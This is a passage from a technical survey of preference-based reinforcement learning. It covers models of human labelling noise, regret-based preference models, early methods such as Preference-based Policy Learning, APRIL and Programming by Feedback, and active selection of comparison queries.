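In both models, mistakes become very rare as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people sometimes slip up even when the answer is obvious. They therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random:

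P(A) = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−d)) + 0.05

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, made the opposite assumption about obvious cases. In their *ridge* model, which they tested with a handful of comparisons per task, a person makes mistakes only when the difference is below a threshold δ:

- P(A) = 0 if d < −δ
- P(A) = 1 if d > δ
- P(A) = (δ + d) / 2δ in between

The program doesn't know δ, so it treats every value from 0 to a maximum M as equally likely. It also lets δ vary from one answer to the next, because with a fixed δ a single unusually large mistake could stop the program from finding a utility function that fits all the other answers. Averaging over δ gives

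P(A) = ½ + (d / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |d|))

for differences up to M. With M = 2 and d = 1, the person picks A 92 per cent of the time. M has the same units as utility, which makes it easy to interpret. But the model still completely rules out any utility function under which the person has made a mistake larger than M.

The models differ most when one behaviour is clearly better. This table gives the chance that a person picks the worse one:

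| Model | Difference of 1 | Difference of 3 | Difference of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, σ = 1 | 24% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| Logistic | 27% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Logistic with 10% random answers | 29% | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Ridge, δ = 2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Allowing for random answers looks safest when contractors answer a query every three to five seconds, but the ridge model is easier to defend when an expert carefully watches a few whole runs.

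In all four models, people make most of their mistakes when the two behaviours are about equally good. Akrour and colleagues point out that such close comparisons occur both early in training, when every attempt is bad, and later, when every attempt is good. They also note that, under any noise model, a program can measure whether a person's answers are consistent with one another but not whether they match what the person wants.

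### One answer, step by step

Suppose the current reward model predicts total rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 for two clips. The difference is 1, so the logistic model gives the first clip a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731 of being preferred. Including the 10 per cent chance of a random answer changes this to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

The program then measures how badly it predicted the person's answer, using the *cross-entropy loss*:

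loss = −Σ [μ(A) ln P(A) + μ(B) ln P(B)]

The sum runs over all the labels collected so far. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the person called the clips equally good, both are ½. If the person couldn't compare the clips, Christiano and colleagues discard the pair. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.708 = 0.345 if the person picks the first clip and −ln 0.292 = 1.231 if they pick the second. For a tie, the loss is 0.788, which the program can reduce to 0.693 by making the two totals equal.

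The program fits the reward model by repeatedly adjusting it to lower the total loss. The allowance for random answers limits how much one answer can distort the fit. If the predicted totals were 10 and 0 and the person chose the second clip, the loss under the plain logistic model would be 10.0. With the allowance, the loss from one answer can't exceed about 3.0.

The formula uses only each clip's total predicted reward, so an answer shifts the prediction at every step of a clip by the same amount. The predicted reward therefore falls even for good steps in a rejected clip, until similar steps appear in preferred clips.

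Every label also counts equally. Wirth and colleagues note that it might make sense to weight comparisons involving dangerous behaviour more heavily, since an error there could cause an accident, but none of the methods they surveyed did so.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons of clips cannot determine some properties of the reward function. The first is its zero point. The hopper's reward is about 1 per step for standing and 3 for moving, so the totals over a one-second clip of 125 steps are about 125 and 375. If the learned reward is 5 lower at every step, the totals become −500 and −250. The difference is still 250, so every predicted probability stays the same.

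This shift is harmless if all runs have the same length, but the hopper's run ends when it falls. The best policy under the shifted reward is therefore to fall as fast as possible. Moving well for a full 1,000 steps scores −2,000, while falling after 20 steps scores no worse than about −100.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran into this problem in small grid worlds whose runs end at a goal (*Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, 2022). Without a fix, the summed-reward model performed catastrophically with both human and simulated answers. They suggest this problem may be one reason researchers commonly force all runs to the same length. Christiano and colleagues shift their learned rewards to an average of zero, while Bıyık and colleagues set the reward of one arbitrary point to zero. Each convention picks one of many reward functions that fit equally well, without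 providing evidence that it is the right one.

The comparisons also leave the reward's scale open. In the probit model, doubling every reward and doubling σ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so someone with strong preferences who answers carelessly can look the same as someone with mild preferences who answers carefully. A robot that maximises only the learned reward behaves the same at any scale. But the scale matters when an engineer adds the learned reward to a hand-designed one, as Nayak and colleagues did for their off-road vehicle, because the comparisons don't determine how much weight the learned part should get.

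A person who never makes mistakes when comparing outcomes can reveal less about the reward than one who does. Knox and colleagues imagine a robot that can either take a safe action worth 0 or gamble, with equal chances of winning W and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if W is 11 but not if W is 9. A person who always prefers the higher total gives the same answers in both cases, ranking winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, so those answers aren't enough to determine which action is better. If the person's mistakes follow a logistic formula, W can be inferred from how often they occur. But this requires the mistakes to follow the formula closely, which is not a safe assumption.

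### Do people add up rewards?

The summed-reward model assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens within it. Knox and colleagues give a counterexample. A robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, but nearly anyone would prefer the first.

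They propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which the robot's decisions fall short of the best possible ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V* and Q* are the expected totals V and Q from the advantage formula behind COACH, except that the robot goes on to behave perfectly instead of following its current policy. Each term is that advantage with its sign reversed. When actions have no random effects, the sum simplifies to

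regret = V*(first state) − [reward in the clip + V*(last state)]

The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Replacing summed reward with regret in the logistic formula gives the first clip a probability of 98 per cent.

Knox and colleagues tested this on people using a game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road, coins add a dollar, roadblocks subtract one, reaching the destination earns 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. People recruited online learned the rules by playing, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After the researchers removed those who didn't understand the task, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

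On comparisons held out from the fit, the average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond roughly to giving the person's actual answer a probability of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. The regret model therefore described people's preferences better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. In a second test, which supports this result, people still tended to prefer the path that left the van better placed when pairs had the same difference in summed reward.

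With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had gathered part of the data solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that part, the model did worse than a van that moved at random.

The regret model takes more computation because V* changes whenever the fitted reward function does. Knox and colleagues approximated V* with a set of policies prepared in advance. Their experiment favoured the regret model in one respect, because their subjects had learned the rules and the exact rewards, whereas someone watching a hopper has little idea what the best possible torques would achieve.

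Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge instead of changing the formula. They taught some people to compare van paths by summed reward and others by regret, and both groups learned to. They then trained new people the same way and had them judge a different game, involving a spaceship. The training in summed reward carried over to this game, but the training in regret had no measurable effect. Still, the regret model fit the judgments of untrained people better than the summed-reward model fit the judgments of people trained in summed reward. Each group had only ten people, but this is good evidence that regret is closer to how people judge without training.

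Getting people to follow a model doesn't guarantee a better reward function. In the van game, training people to judge by summed reward made the rewards learned from their answers worse. The researchers attribute this to the information that summed reward leaves undetermined. A lighter intervention, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", moved nine people's answers slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect on the answers. With either question, the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

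### Why the wrong assumption often works

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that Christiano and colleagues had so much success with summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both models use the same logistic formula, applied to a sum of one number per step. When a program fits summed reward to answers that reflect regret, it therefore learns each step's advantage under perfect behaviour rather than its reward.

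This advantage is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for all others. Using it as the reward still leads to the best policy and makes learning easier, because the robot finds out immediately whether an action was good. The robot could even skip reinforcement learning and always take the action with the highest advantage.

Errors in the fit can spoil this. If the best actions come out slightly above 0 along a path that returns to its starting point, the robot can collect reward by repeating the loop forever. Knox and colleagues found that the harm depends on the total reward available from such loops. This is another reason the zero point matters, since adding a small constant to every step can make a loop's total reward positive.

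### What people expect to happen next

Regret-based models also make a questionable assumption, that people know what perfect behaviour would achieve. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer a path to the left. A program that uses the real layout and assumes that the person knows it will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

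Marklund and Van Roy propose the *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward in the clip plus V(last state), the reward the person expects to follow, whether or not that expectation is correct. The program learns the reward function and V together, so it can represent the person's mistaken belief in V and still assign the reward to the treasure. They prove that this separation works under certain conditions on the person's preferences. They also show that the method recovers a suitable reward function if people judge by summed reward, while fitting a summed-reward model generally fails if people judge by bootstrapped return. They support the method with a proof and computer experiments, but not with the kind of human data that Knox and colleagues collected for regret.

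*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) asks less of raters, who only have to imagine the robot continuing to act as it does now. The method shows each pair of clips to several raters and inverts the logistic formula to turn the share who prefer one clip into a difference in value. If 73 out of 100 prefer the first clip, for example, the difference is about 1.0. The program uses these differences to improve the policy directly, without a reward model.

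Some experimental evidence suggests that people's expectations about the robot affect their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) had people compare two videos of a simulated car driving legally, one fast and one cautious. Beforehand, one of three 46-person groups watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched nothing. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the one that had watched nothing, and the analysis used only the answers people gave with the highest confidence.

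It isn't obvious how competent a rater should assume the robot is. A short route along a cliff is best for a perfect driver but a bad idea for a clumsy one. In a small simulation, Dandekar and colleagues found that a robot that acted at random half the time did better if its teacher allowed for this, with an average return of −7.4 instead of −8.5. But a robot that acted at random 10 per cent of the time did best with a teacher who assumed it would act perfectly. They recommend regularly showing raters typical runs of the current policy before asking for comparisons, which takes little extra work because the robot produces such runs anyway.

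The dispute also affects experiments that use a simulated teacher instead of people, because the teacher needs a rule for answering. *PEBBLE* and many later methods have relied on such teachers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids short clips for this reason and has its simulated teacher compare whole trajectories by summed reward. Summed reward and regret always favour the same run if both runs start in the same state, continue to the end of the task and involve no chance events. They often favour different clips when the clips last only a second or two, so a method that needs few labels from a simulated teacher may need more from a person.

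## Training a robot with a few dozen comparisons of whole behaviours

The first methods for training robots from comparisons showed the teacher whole runs instead of clips, and most needed about 40 runs or fewer. They needed so few because the robot or a simulator did most of the searching, and because the program learned preferences over a description of the robot's behaviour.

### Robots that are hard to simulate

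Akrour and colleagues developed Preference-based Policy Learning in 2011 with robot swarms in mind. A swarm consists of many small, cheap and possibly unreliable robots. Simulating one takes a lot of computation, because the amount needed grows faster than the number of robots. The simulation is also inaccurate, because manufacturing differences make supposedly identical robots behave differently. An expert also cannot show a single robot its part. They therefore wanted a method that could run on the robots themselves and learn from between a few dozen and a couple of hundred expert rankings.

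For small teams, demonstration has since become more practical. *EgoSwarm* (2026) trained teams of robots, mostly in threes, on first-person recordings of groups of people working together. The robots succeeded 72.2 per cent of the time on average across three kinds of physical task. Three people can act out the roles of three robots, but it would be hard to do the same for hundreds of robots.

Researchers still use preferences to train swarms, but the preferences don't always come from people. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025) adjusted the policies of a fleet of crewless boats using labels from a language model. The boats performed their task about as well as before when the learned reward had a weight of up to 5, but their success rate fell to zero at weights of 25 or more.

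### Describing the behaviour, not the controller

A small neural network controlled each robot in the 2011 experiments, turning eight infrared sensor readings into two motor commands. The network had 121 weights, so a policy was a list of 121 numbers. Learning directly which lists the expert likes is hard because similar lists can produce very different behaviour. A tiny change in the weights that makes the robot turn left instead of right at the first obstacle may send it to another part of the maze.

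Akrour and colleagues instead built a description of each run from the robot's own log:

1. At every time step, the robot records its eight sensor readings and two motor commands, which makes a list of ten numbers.
2. The program compares this list with a set of stored situations. If it differs from every one of them by more than 0.45 in at least one number, the program stores it as a new situation.
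3. After the run, the program works out the share of time steps that the robot spent close to each situation.

The earlier example of a robot that divides its time between driving freely, touching a wall and standing still is a small version of this description. Here the robot discovers the situations itself instead of an engineer choosing them, and they have no names. When it discovers a new one, the program gives all earlier runs a share of 0 for it, so old rankings remain usable.

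The description is useful because runs with similar descriptions involve similar behaviour, so a judgement about one run also provides evidence about others. It is no shorter than the list of weights and could contain several hundred numbers, though it stayed below 1,000 in the experiments.

The description leaves out the order of events, so a robot that explores and then rests gets the same description as one that rests and then explores. It is also useless in an empty room, where the sensor readings are alike at every moment. Finer distinctions between situations are hard to handle, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the precision.

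### Seventy attempts for every one shown

Preference-based Policy Learning repeats four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks the run among all the earlier ones.
3. The program fits a utility function to the ranking with a ranking SVM. The utility of a run is a weighted sum of its time shares.
4. The robot trains itself. It makes random changes to the weights of its best controller, tries out the resulting policies and scores each run with the utility function. After several rounds, it demonstrates the policy with the highest score.

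In the fourth step, the robot tried seven policies per round, for ten rounds in a maze task and five in a task with two robots. So for each run the expert judged, the robot made 70 runs in the maze task, or 35 in the two-robot task, that the expert did not see.

The utility function alone would give the robot no reason to try anything new, because situations that haven't appeared in a ranked run have a weight of zero. The program therefore adds a bonus for novelty:

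score = utility + α × novelty

To calculate novelty, it compares the new run with each earlier demonstration:

(a + b − c) / (√(a + c) × √(b + c))

Here a is the number of situations that only the new run visited, b the number that only the earlier run visited, and c the number that both visited. The novelty is the lowest of these values, and it is −1 if the new run visited exactly the same situations as an earlier one. The program raises α after a demonstration that improves on the earlier ones and lowers it otherwise.

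Akrour and colleagues designed the method to work without a simulator, but they tested it only in one, with a simulated teacher giving all the rankings. In the first task, a robot had to cross a maze. Its sensors reached only 6 centimetres, so all places away from the walls looked alike. A run lasted 2,000 steps, about twice as many as a robot that knew the way would have needed. The teacher preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and treated small differences as ties.

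Across 41 repetitions, the robot needed an average of 39 demonstrations to reach the goal. It needed 140 when the teacher judged every policy directly, without a learned utility function. Learning a utility function over the 121 network weights was no faster than using none.

In the second task, two robots with the same controller had to explore an arena while staying close together. The teacher counted the floor tiles that either robot visited while the two were near each other. This time the learned utility function reduced the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten.

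These savings required more robot time. With 70 unseen attempts per demonstration, the maze took roughly 2,700 runs, almost 20 times as many as when the expert judged every run. The 39 demonstrations also required more than 39 comparisons, because the expert had to find each run's place in the full ranking. Comparing each new run with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on, could take up to 171 comparisons. In the group's later programs, starting with *APRIL*, the expert only judges whether the new run beats the best one so far.

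Learning preferences didn't always help. In a 4-by-4 grid, a program that only looked for novel behaviour found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, while Preference-based Policy Learning needed about 30. But novelty alone did worse than the teacher's direct judgements in the two larger tasks, where there are far more useless behaviours to try.

### Programming by Feedback

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour and colleagues avoided most of the unseen runs. For most tasks, the robot first took random actions and recorded the results. The program used these recordings to estimate a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then searched for better policies without moving the robot.

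The program also tracked many possible utility functions instead of a single best fit. It used the ridge noise model to allow for the teacher's mistakes and chose each new run by a criterion called expected utility of selection. The teacher watched one new run at a time and compared it with their memory of the best one so far.

| Task | Source of experience | Comparisons needed | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
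| Cart-pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 33,000 recorded steps | About 2 | Simulated teacher |
| Ride a bicycle without falling | Simulator | About 15 | Simulated teacher |
| Find the best squares in a 25-state grid | 1,000 recorded steps | About 30 | Simulated teacher |
| Nao robot, 13 states | 1,000 recorded steps | 10 | Not stated |
| Nao robot, 20 states | 1,000 recorded steps | 24 | Not stated |

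Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, had three possible actions and had to reach a target position, such as a raised hand, within ten steps. In the 13-state version the target was at least five actions away. In the 20-state version it was ten away, so any wasted move meant failure. Akrour and colleagues wrote on a conference poster that "all experts (and us) made mistakes", which suggests that the researchers answered some of the questions themselves.

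The cart-pole needed only two comparisons, which is surprisingly few. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four cases, so nearly all the information the program needed must have been in its description of the task and the recorded steps. The description had nine features, each measuring how much time the pole spent near a particular combination of angle and speed. One of these combinations was close to balance, and the program only had to learn that the teacher preferred it.

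The grid needed many more comparisons even though it looks simpler. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to the description, which recorded the time spent on each square but not which squares were neighbours. When the program learned that one square was good, it therefore learned nothing about the squares next to it.

A comparison with a 2012 method by Wilson and colleagues also suggests that how runs are described matters. Their method learned directly which policy parameters fit the teacher's answers, and needed about 15 comparisons for the cart-pole and 20 for the bicycle. Akrour and colleagues needed fewer for the bicycle, which they attribute to learning over descriptions of runs, since this left about a fifth as many parameters to estimate. But the two bicycle experiments differed in other ways, including the actions available to the rider.

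### Underestimating the teacher

The grid experiment also tested what happens when the program is wrong about how reliable its teacher is. In the ridge model, M is the largest difference in utility that a teacher could still get wrong. The researchers gave the simulated teacher an M of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and had the program assume either the correct value or a higher one.

As expected, the robot learned more slowly from a less reliable teacher. Surprisingly, teachers of the same reliability made more mistakes when the program assumed a higher M.

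If a teacher with an M of 0.25 compares two runs whose utilities differ by 0.3, the teacher is certain to choose the better one. A program that sets M to 1 assumes the teacher has only an 83 per cent chance of choosing correctly, so it learns less from the answer. Its next demonstration is then less likely to be a clear improvement, which makes the next comparison closer. The teacher is then more likely to make a mistake, which would slow learning further.

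The experiment doesn't show that a program should assume its teacher is always right. Akrour and colleagues never tested the opposite error, assuming too low an M, which could do more harm because the ridge model allows no mistakes larger than M. They also used a simulated teacher that makes mistakes only on close comparisons, following the same formula the program uses to interpret its answers. People probably find close comparisons harder too, but they also make mistakes for other reasons, such as boredom or a change of mind.

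### Learning without a transition model

Recording random actions beforehand works for a cart-pole or a small grid, where random behaviour soon reaches most of the relevant states. It works less well for a robot that immediately falls over unless it already has some skill. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues called the need to have enough of this data in advance "unrealistic in many scenarios".

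In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016), the robot collects its data as it learns, without estimating a transition model. In each round, it makes ten runs with its current policy. The program picks the run with the highest estimated utility and requests a comparison with the best run so far. The first round has two comparisons because the program has no utility function yet and must choose runs at random.

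The simplest version of the method fits the utility function's weights w by solving

maximise Σ c(dᵢ), with every weight between −1 and 1

where dᵢ is the utility of the preferred run in comparison i minus the utility of the other run. The function c(d) equals d if d is positive and 2d if it is negative. Getting a comparison wrong by one point therefore costs twice as much as getting one right by one point gains.

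The program then uses all the steps recorded so far to estimate Q(s, a), the total utility to expect after taking action a in state s, and updates the policy:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × e^((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η)

V(s) is a baseline for the state, so Q(s, a) − V(s) serves as the advantage described earlier. If η is 1, the update multiplies the probability of an action with an advantage of 1 by 2.7, relative to that of an action with an advantage of 0. The program sets η to limit how much the policy can change in each round. This prevents the robot from settling too early on one way of behaving, so its runs still differ and the teacher can choose between them.

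The researchers tested the method on the same 25-state grid, where it did better than Programming by Feedback, and on three tasks with continuous movements:

| Task | Comparisons | Runs | Maximum steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a bicycle | 26 | 250 | 50 |
| Swing a pendulum upright | 41 | 400 | 60 |
| Swing up a two-link arm (acrobot) | 16 | 150 | 500 |

A simulated teacher answered every question by comparing the true total rewards, and never made a mistake.

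On the acrobot, where scores closer to zero are better, the method reached a median score of −211.3, while an earlier preference-based method scored −385.2 in the same set-up. An untrained acrobot rarely reaches its goal within 500 steps, which leaves the teacher with nothing to compare, so the researchers made sure that every repetition produced a usable preference within the first three rounds. Otherwise, the robot might have needed many more runs to produce one. On the pendulum task, all versions of the method had difficulty scoring above about −1,900.

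Wirth and colleagues also tried more elaborate versions that estimated how uncertain the utility function was. These took 80 to 150 seconds to fit the weights, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for the simple version, and had no consistent advantage. The researchers concluded that a robot may not need a special exploration strategy, as long as its policy changes slowly enough.

More recent work has returned to transition models but collects the data during training. *UBP2* (2026) learns a transition model and a reward model together, and plans runs that look promising or would reduce its uncertainty. In most test tasks, it succeeded earlier than methods without a transition model.

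### Why so few answers were enough

None of these programs needed to learn the teacher's preferences accurately. Once a robot has found a good way through the maze, it doesn't matter which of two bad routes the teacher dislikes more. In the later programs, the teacher compared each new run with the best so far, so most of the questions were about behaviour that might be worth adopting.

The tasks were also small. The cart-pole has two state variables and the bicycle four, whereas the hopper has eleven. Some behaviours were described by hundreds of features (300 for the acrobot and 700 for the pendulum in the 2016 experiments), but these covered only a few measurements. Neighbouring features overlapped, so one comparison gave information about many of them.

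Deep networks need far more answers. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, wrote that current deep methods need 500 or more and called that number unrealistic. He also pointed out that most research had used simulated users, and that little was known about how well they matched real ones.

People might need more comparisons than the early counts suggest, because those counts came largely from simulated teachers. In the 2011 and 2016 experiments, the simulated teacher never tired and applied the same standard throughout. Most people would find that hard while watching runs of several thousand steps and remembering the best one. The Nao experiment is the only one here that may have involved human answers, and Akrour and colleagues repeated it just five times.

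A few comparisons can still be enough when an engineer can supply a good description of the behaviour. *CRED* (2026) uses a linear reward over trajectory features, as the first methods did. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a program using a Gaussian process needed about 50 queries to predict preferences between pairs of moderate difficulty with at most 10 per cent errors in a simulated human-robot system. A linear model stopped improving before it reached that level, so more answers would not have helped.

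## Choosing which behaviours to compare

A person's answer adds information only if the program couldn't already predict it. Someone who has just preferred a slow, careful run to a fast one that hit a wall will almost certainly make the same choice again, so showing them a similar pair wastes their time. Active query selection avoids such queries. The possible reduction in queries is easiest to see with two features and a person who never makes mistakes.

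### Ten questions about two features

Suppose a robot's reward is a weighted sum of its speed and its distance from obstacles. Doubling both weights changes no preference, so the person's answers depend only on the ratio and signs of the weights. The unknown weights can therefore be represented as a direction in the plane, and at the start all 360 degrees are possible.

Let ψ = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference between the features of two runs. The person picks A if w · ψ is positive, so each query corresponds to a line through the centre of the circle, at right angles to ψ, and the answer rules out every w on one side of that line. If A is one unit faster and B stays one unit further from obstacles, choosing A shows that the weight on speed is larger than the weight on distance from obstacles, which leaves 180 degrees of possible directions for w.

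A program that always puts the next line through the middle of the remaining arc halves the arc with each answer, so ten answers leave 360/1024, or about 0.35 degrees. If the lines point in random directions, the arc left after n answers averages 360/(n + 1) degrees, which is about 33 degrees after ten. It would take 1,023 random queries to bring the average down to 0.35 degrees, because most of the lines would miss the remaining arc. When a line misses, the earlier answers already determine the result, so the query adds no information. Once the arc has shrunk to 33 degrees, a random line crosses it only 18 per cent of the time.

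### What noise and extra features change

People sometimes make mistakes when they answer. If a person gets 10 per cent of queries wrong at random, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so getting the 10 bits needed for ten halvings takes at least 19 answers.

Mistakes slow learning more under the logistic model, because they are most likely on the queries that would otherwise be most informative. When a line passes through the middle of a narrow arc, the two runs are almost equally good under every weight that is still possible, so the person's answer is close to a coin toss and no longer halves the arc. In the long run, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, whether the program chooses its queries well or at random. Choosing well reduces the number of answers needed by a fixed fraction. If the runs in each pair differ enough in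 their features to allow a utility difference of up to 5, a program that chooses well needs about a quarter as many answers as one that chooses at random, compared with a hundredth as many in the example without noise.

In the simulated human-robot system of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, however, noise increased the relative advantage of active over random selection, though it also raised the number of queries needed. To predict preferences with a 10 per cent error rate, the program needed 958 random queries, 563 chosen by information gain (explained below), or 413 chosen by the boundary lookahead criterion. These counts are far above the 50 or so reported for pairs of moderate difficulty, presumably because this test set was balanced between close and clear comparisons.

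Each answer also narrows each unknown less when there are more features. With two features there is one unknown angle, but with eleven there are ten, and ten perfect halvings of the possibilities shrink the range of each angle only by about half. Random queries also become less wasteful compared with chosen ones, because almost any question splits the remaining possibilities fairly evenly when a program has yet to ask about most directions.

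### Asking where plausible policies disagree

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) tested two ways of choosing queries against random choice. Their program assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever of two short runs is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. It uses the answers so far to sample policies that the expert might have in mind.

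In *query by disagreement*, the program picks a starting state, draws two of these policies and estimates how far apart their runs would be:

disagreement = E[f(run of policy 1, run of policy 2)]

Here f adds up the distances between the two runs' states and actions at each step. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the program shows the expert the two runs. Otherwise, it tries another starting state. Wilson and colleagues set the threshold at a difference that the expert would judge correctly 95 per cent of the time, so the method tends to avoid pairs that look alike.

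In *expected belief change*, the program generates many candidate pairs and calculates how much each answer would alter its beliefs about the target policy θ:

expected change = Σ P(answer) × ∫ |P(θ before the answer) − P(θ after the answer)| dθ

The sum runs over the two possible answers. If answers are noise-free, a query that splits the plausible policies evenly scores 1. One that splits them 90 to 10 scores only 0.36, because there is a 90% chance that the answer will rule out only 10% of them.

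A simulated expert answered the queries in four tasks. In Mountain Car, the program needed more than 500 random queries to do as well as it did with 50 chosen by expected belief change. Random pairs often looked almost identical, and later pairs repeated earlier ones. Active selection also helped a great deal on the cart-pole. It made little difference on the acrobot, where 25 random queries were already enough, or on the bicycle. Every bicycle run started close to balance, so good and bad riding were easy to tell apart and good policies weren't rare.

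Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute. The comparison with random queries somewhat favoured both methods, because the random method generated its runs from policies drawn before any answers had come in. Part of the tenfold saving in Mountain Car may therefore come from showing runs of more plausible policies, rather than from choosing well among them.

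### Looking for a run better than the best so far

A program that only wants a good policy doesn't need to resolve every uncertainty about the reward. In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues therefore judged a candidate run by how good the robot's best run is likely to be after the comparison. This is the *expected utility of selection*:

EUS(u) = average over plausible w of max(w · u, w · u*)

Here u describes the candidate run by the share of time it spends in each situation, as in their 2011 method, and u* describes the best run so far. The formula takes the maximum because the robot can keep the old run if the expert rejects the new one.

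Suppose two utility functions are equally plausible, and the best run so far is worth 5 under both:

| Candidate | Worth under function 1 | Worth under function 2 | Average worth | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.25 |

The program shows B, even though A is better on average, because the expert's answer will either reveal a run worth 9 or leave the robot with one worth 5. If the expert makes no mistakes, showing C would identify the right utility function just as well as showing B, but the robot would gain almost nothing from it.

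This criterion replaced the novelty bonus from 2011. Some of the plausible utility functions assign a high value to situations that don't appear in any ranked run, so averaging over the functions already encourages the robot to try those situations.

Averaging over every plausible w is too slow when there are hundreds of features. APRIL instead fits two ranking SVMs, one as if the expert had preferred the candidate (w⁺) and one as if the expert had preferred the old run (w⁻), and combines them:

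approximate EUS(u) = (w⁺ · u) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻ · u*) / F(w⁻)

The SVM minimises F, the size of the weights plus the penalty for contradicted answers. A large F means that the imagined answer fits badly with earlier ones, so dividing by F makes that outcome count less.

Akrour and colleagues tested the approximation on an artificial problem where the task was to find the best of 1,000 random points for a hidden set of weights. It worked well, but random selection caught up as they raised the number of dimensions from 10 to 100. Any criterion would have a smaller advantage over random selection in higher dimensions, but the approximation also gets worse, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

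They then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on Mountain Car and on the simulated cancer-treatment task, averaging over 101 runs with a simulated expert. APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons on both tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy on its second attempt for the cancer task and after about seven attempts for Mountain Car, but it started with an expert's demonstration, while APRIL received only one bit per run. A general-purpose optimisation program didn't reach the same level on either task. Neither comparison shows how much the choice of queries contributed. Measuring that would have required running APRIL with random queries.

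### Removing as many reward functions as possible

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, returned to the aim of the circle example, which is to learn the weights themselves. Their program keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and picks the query that should remove the most of it, even if the person gives the less helpful of the two answers:

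choose the pair that maximises min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

The expectation is over the current distribution of w. P(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w would pick A, so E[1 − P(A | w)] is the share of the distribution that an answer of A removes. If the person makes no mistakes, the best query removes half of it, as on the circle.

The program also creates its own queries by adjusting the actions in both runs to raise the score, instead of choosing from a list of recorded runs. In a driving simulator, it found the right reward faster than programs that chose queries at random or didn't create their own.

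*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) restates a guarantee that the method, given ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best possible strategy, removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. Guaranteeing 95 per cent as much volume takes about three times as many queries. The proof ignores errors from the program's sampling and from its search for the best pair.

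### Questions that a person can answer

A query can get the highest possible score for removing volume even though its answer reveals nothing about the person's weights. If the program shows two identical runs, a person who answers by the logistic model picks each one half the time, whatever their weights. Both expectations are then ½, which is the maximum.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes *information gain* instead, which separates the robot's uncertainty from the person's:

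information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, which for a yes-or-no answer ranges from 0 bits, if the answer is certain, to 1 bit, if both answers are equally likely. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be even if they knew their own weights. A query scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it easily.

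Suppose that half of the plausible weights favour A and the other half favour B by the same amount. Under the logistic model, the two criteria give these scores:

| Difference in utility | Chance that the person picks the better run | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical runs) | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.5 | 0.94 bits |

Volume removal scores these queries equally, but the last is worth about six times as much as the one above it. The program estimates both terms from about 1,000 sampled sets of weights.

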